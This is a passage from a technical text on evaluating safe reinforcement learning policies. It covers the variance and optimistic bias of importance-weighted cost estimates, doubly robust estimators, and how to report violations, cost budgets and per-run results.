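where the product runs over the steps of episode $i$. People can supply the costs $C_i$ by labelling the recordings. An episode that is twice as likely under the new policy counts twice.

The estimate is unbiased if the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the episodes. Suppose the ratio at each step is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average squared weight is $1.01^{100}$, or 2.7, after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. As a rule of thumb, the recordings are worth as many fresh episodes as their number divided by the average squared weight. Ten thousand recordings are therefore worth about 3,700 fresh episodes if each has 100 steps, but less than one if each has 1,000.

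The errors also tend to make the new policy look safer than it is. After 1,000 steps, the average weight in this example is still 1, but a typical weight is only about 0.007, because a few very large weights make up most of the average. An estimate from a few hundred recordings will usually miss those large weights and come out too low. If the old policy never took the actions that lead to a crash, no weighting of its recordings can show how often the new policy will crash.

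Designers can instead train a cost critic for the new policy on the recordings. This reduces variance but introduces the critic's bias. *Doubly robust* estimators start from the critic's prediction and add a weighted correction for its errors on the recorded steps, much as prediction-powered inference corrects a cost model. They still need recordings of behaviour like the new policy's. Off-policy estimates are therefore more useful for rejecting a policy that looks dangerous than for approving one that looks safe. A policy that passes still needs supervised trials.

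### What to report

An evaluation should report missed violations and false alarms separately, measured on the final policy's behaviour. Accuracy on held-out training labels can't replace these measurements, because training the policy changes which mistakes matter. It should also state how many unflagged episodes people watched, how often the labellers agreed and how many cases they skipped.

Tetteh and Fleming found that a car that hardly moves rarely hits anything, so evaluations should measure task progress alongside cost. Li and colleagues set different cost budgets for different tasks because a loose budget makes an easy task trivial and a tight one can make a hard task impossible. Gong and colleagues tested each method with three budgets per task, which guards against a conclusion that depends on one convenient value. Reporting the results for each budget separately would also show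 whether a policy meets only the loosest one.

The mean cost over several training runs can be within budget even when many of the runs exceed it. On the Goal task, PbCRL's mean true cost was 18.50 against a budget of 20, with a standard deviation of 2.03 over five runs. If run costs are normally distributed, about 23 per cent of runs would exceed the budget. The same calculation gives 33 per cent for Button and 48 per cent for Push, although the mean was within budget on both. Five runs are too few to estimate these shares well, so a paper should report the cost of every run.

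Comparisons between methods also need several runs. With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so a one-sided permutation test can't give a $p$-value below 0.05, even if every run of one method is safer than every run of the other. Watching more episodes from the same six policies doesn't lower this limit. But designers who intend to deploy one particular policy need to know how safe it is, so they should use most of their human labels on its episodes.
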